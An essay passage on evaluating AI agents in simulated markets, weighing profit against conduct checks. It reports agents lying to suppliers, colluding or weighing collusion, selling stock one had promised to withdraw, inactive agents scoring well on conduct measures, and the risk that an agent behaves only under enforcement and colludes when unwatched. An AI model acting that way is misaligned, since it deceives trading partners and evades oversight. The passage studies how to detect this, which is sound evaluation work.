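Zheng and colleagues conclude that inequality rose without producing a monopoly, but the profits are less reassuring. The share of the four largest firms seems to include the cash that every firm started with, which makes the firms look more equal. By average profit, the best four models earned 73% of the total, and the best two earned more than half.

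The measures also do not all describe the same thing. If the four largest of twenty firms hold 23%, the HHI of those shares cannot exceed about 0.06. Zheng and colleagues must have based their HHI on something else, perhaps sales, so readers can't combine it with the other rows.

These figures also don't measure how customers fared. Concentration can rise because firms collude or because the best firms charge less and win more customers. Profit margins in *Market-Bench* shrank over time, which suggests that buyers gained from competition, but buyers often found firms out of stock. The firm with the best record, run by OpenAI's o3, supplied only 42% of what customers wanted from it. An evaluation that takes customers into account should therefore report prices and unmet demand as well as the firms' results.

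### Combining results with checks on conduct

The simplest way to combine earnings and violations into one score is to subtract a fine for each violation. Suppose one agent earns $9,000 and lies to suppliers five times, while another earns $8,000 honestly. The honest agent ranks higher if the fine is more than $200 per lie. But someone has to choose the fine, and an agent can still raise its score by lying whenever a lie earns more than the fine.

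Evaluators can avoid putting a monetary value on violations by disqualifying agents that commit a serious one and comparing the balances of the rest. This works badly for rare violations. Opus 5.5 did not collude in any of its four Arena games, but an agent that colludes in half its games would have a one in sixteen chance of the same record. The roughly thirty times Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it are better evidence than the four clean games, although they are not all independent.

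Agents can also pass checks on conduct by doing very little. In *Market-Bench*, the model Qwen3 30B-A3B never made a valid bid and sold nothing, yet it scored 0.80 for order stability. GPT-4o, which made a profit of 7,619, scored 0.64. Zheng and colleagues warn that such measures are misleading for inactive firms. Inactive agents can also do well on counts of misconduct, so it is better to report rates, such as refunds paid per valid request and agreements broken per agreement made.

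Both fines and disqualification depend on recognizing violations. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model had in front of it, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule protects agents that honestly misremember a price, but it misses lies about figures that are no longer in the agent's context, unless the agent's reasoning reveals them. A fixed list of violations also leaves out any that nobody anticipated. For example, a list might well include false quotes but not the sale of stock that an agent had promised to withdraw, which GPT-6 Sol carried out.

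Another approach is to build the consequences into the environment. The management could answer complaints, order refunds and fine cartels, so that misconduct would lower an agent's final balance. This is closer to how real markets work, but it mainly tests how agents respond to enforcement. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it called collusion "risky and probably against the rules". An agent that thinks this way might behave well under strict management and collude once nobody is watching. Running the same market with and without enforcement would show how much an agent's conduct depends on it.

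Evaluators can also report results separately instead of combining them into one score. For a market, these could be the agent's own balance, its effect on rivals as measured by matched replacement, the prices and shortages customers faced, and the rate of each kind of violation. In a simulation, evaluators could also restart runs to check whether a violation affected the outcome. This approach takes many more runs and does not produce a ranking. For a Mythos 5 run with a lockout and a truce, the report would list both, and the reader would still have to decide how much it matters that the agents undid the lockout themselves.
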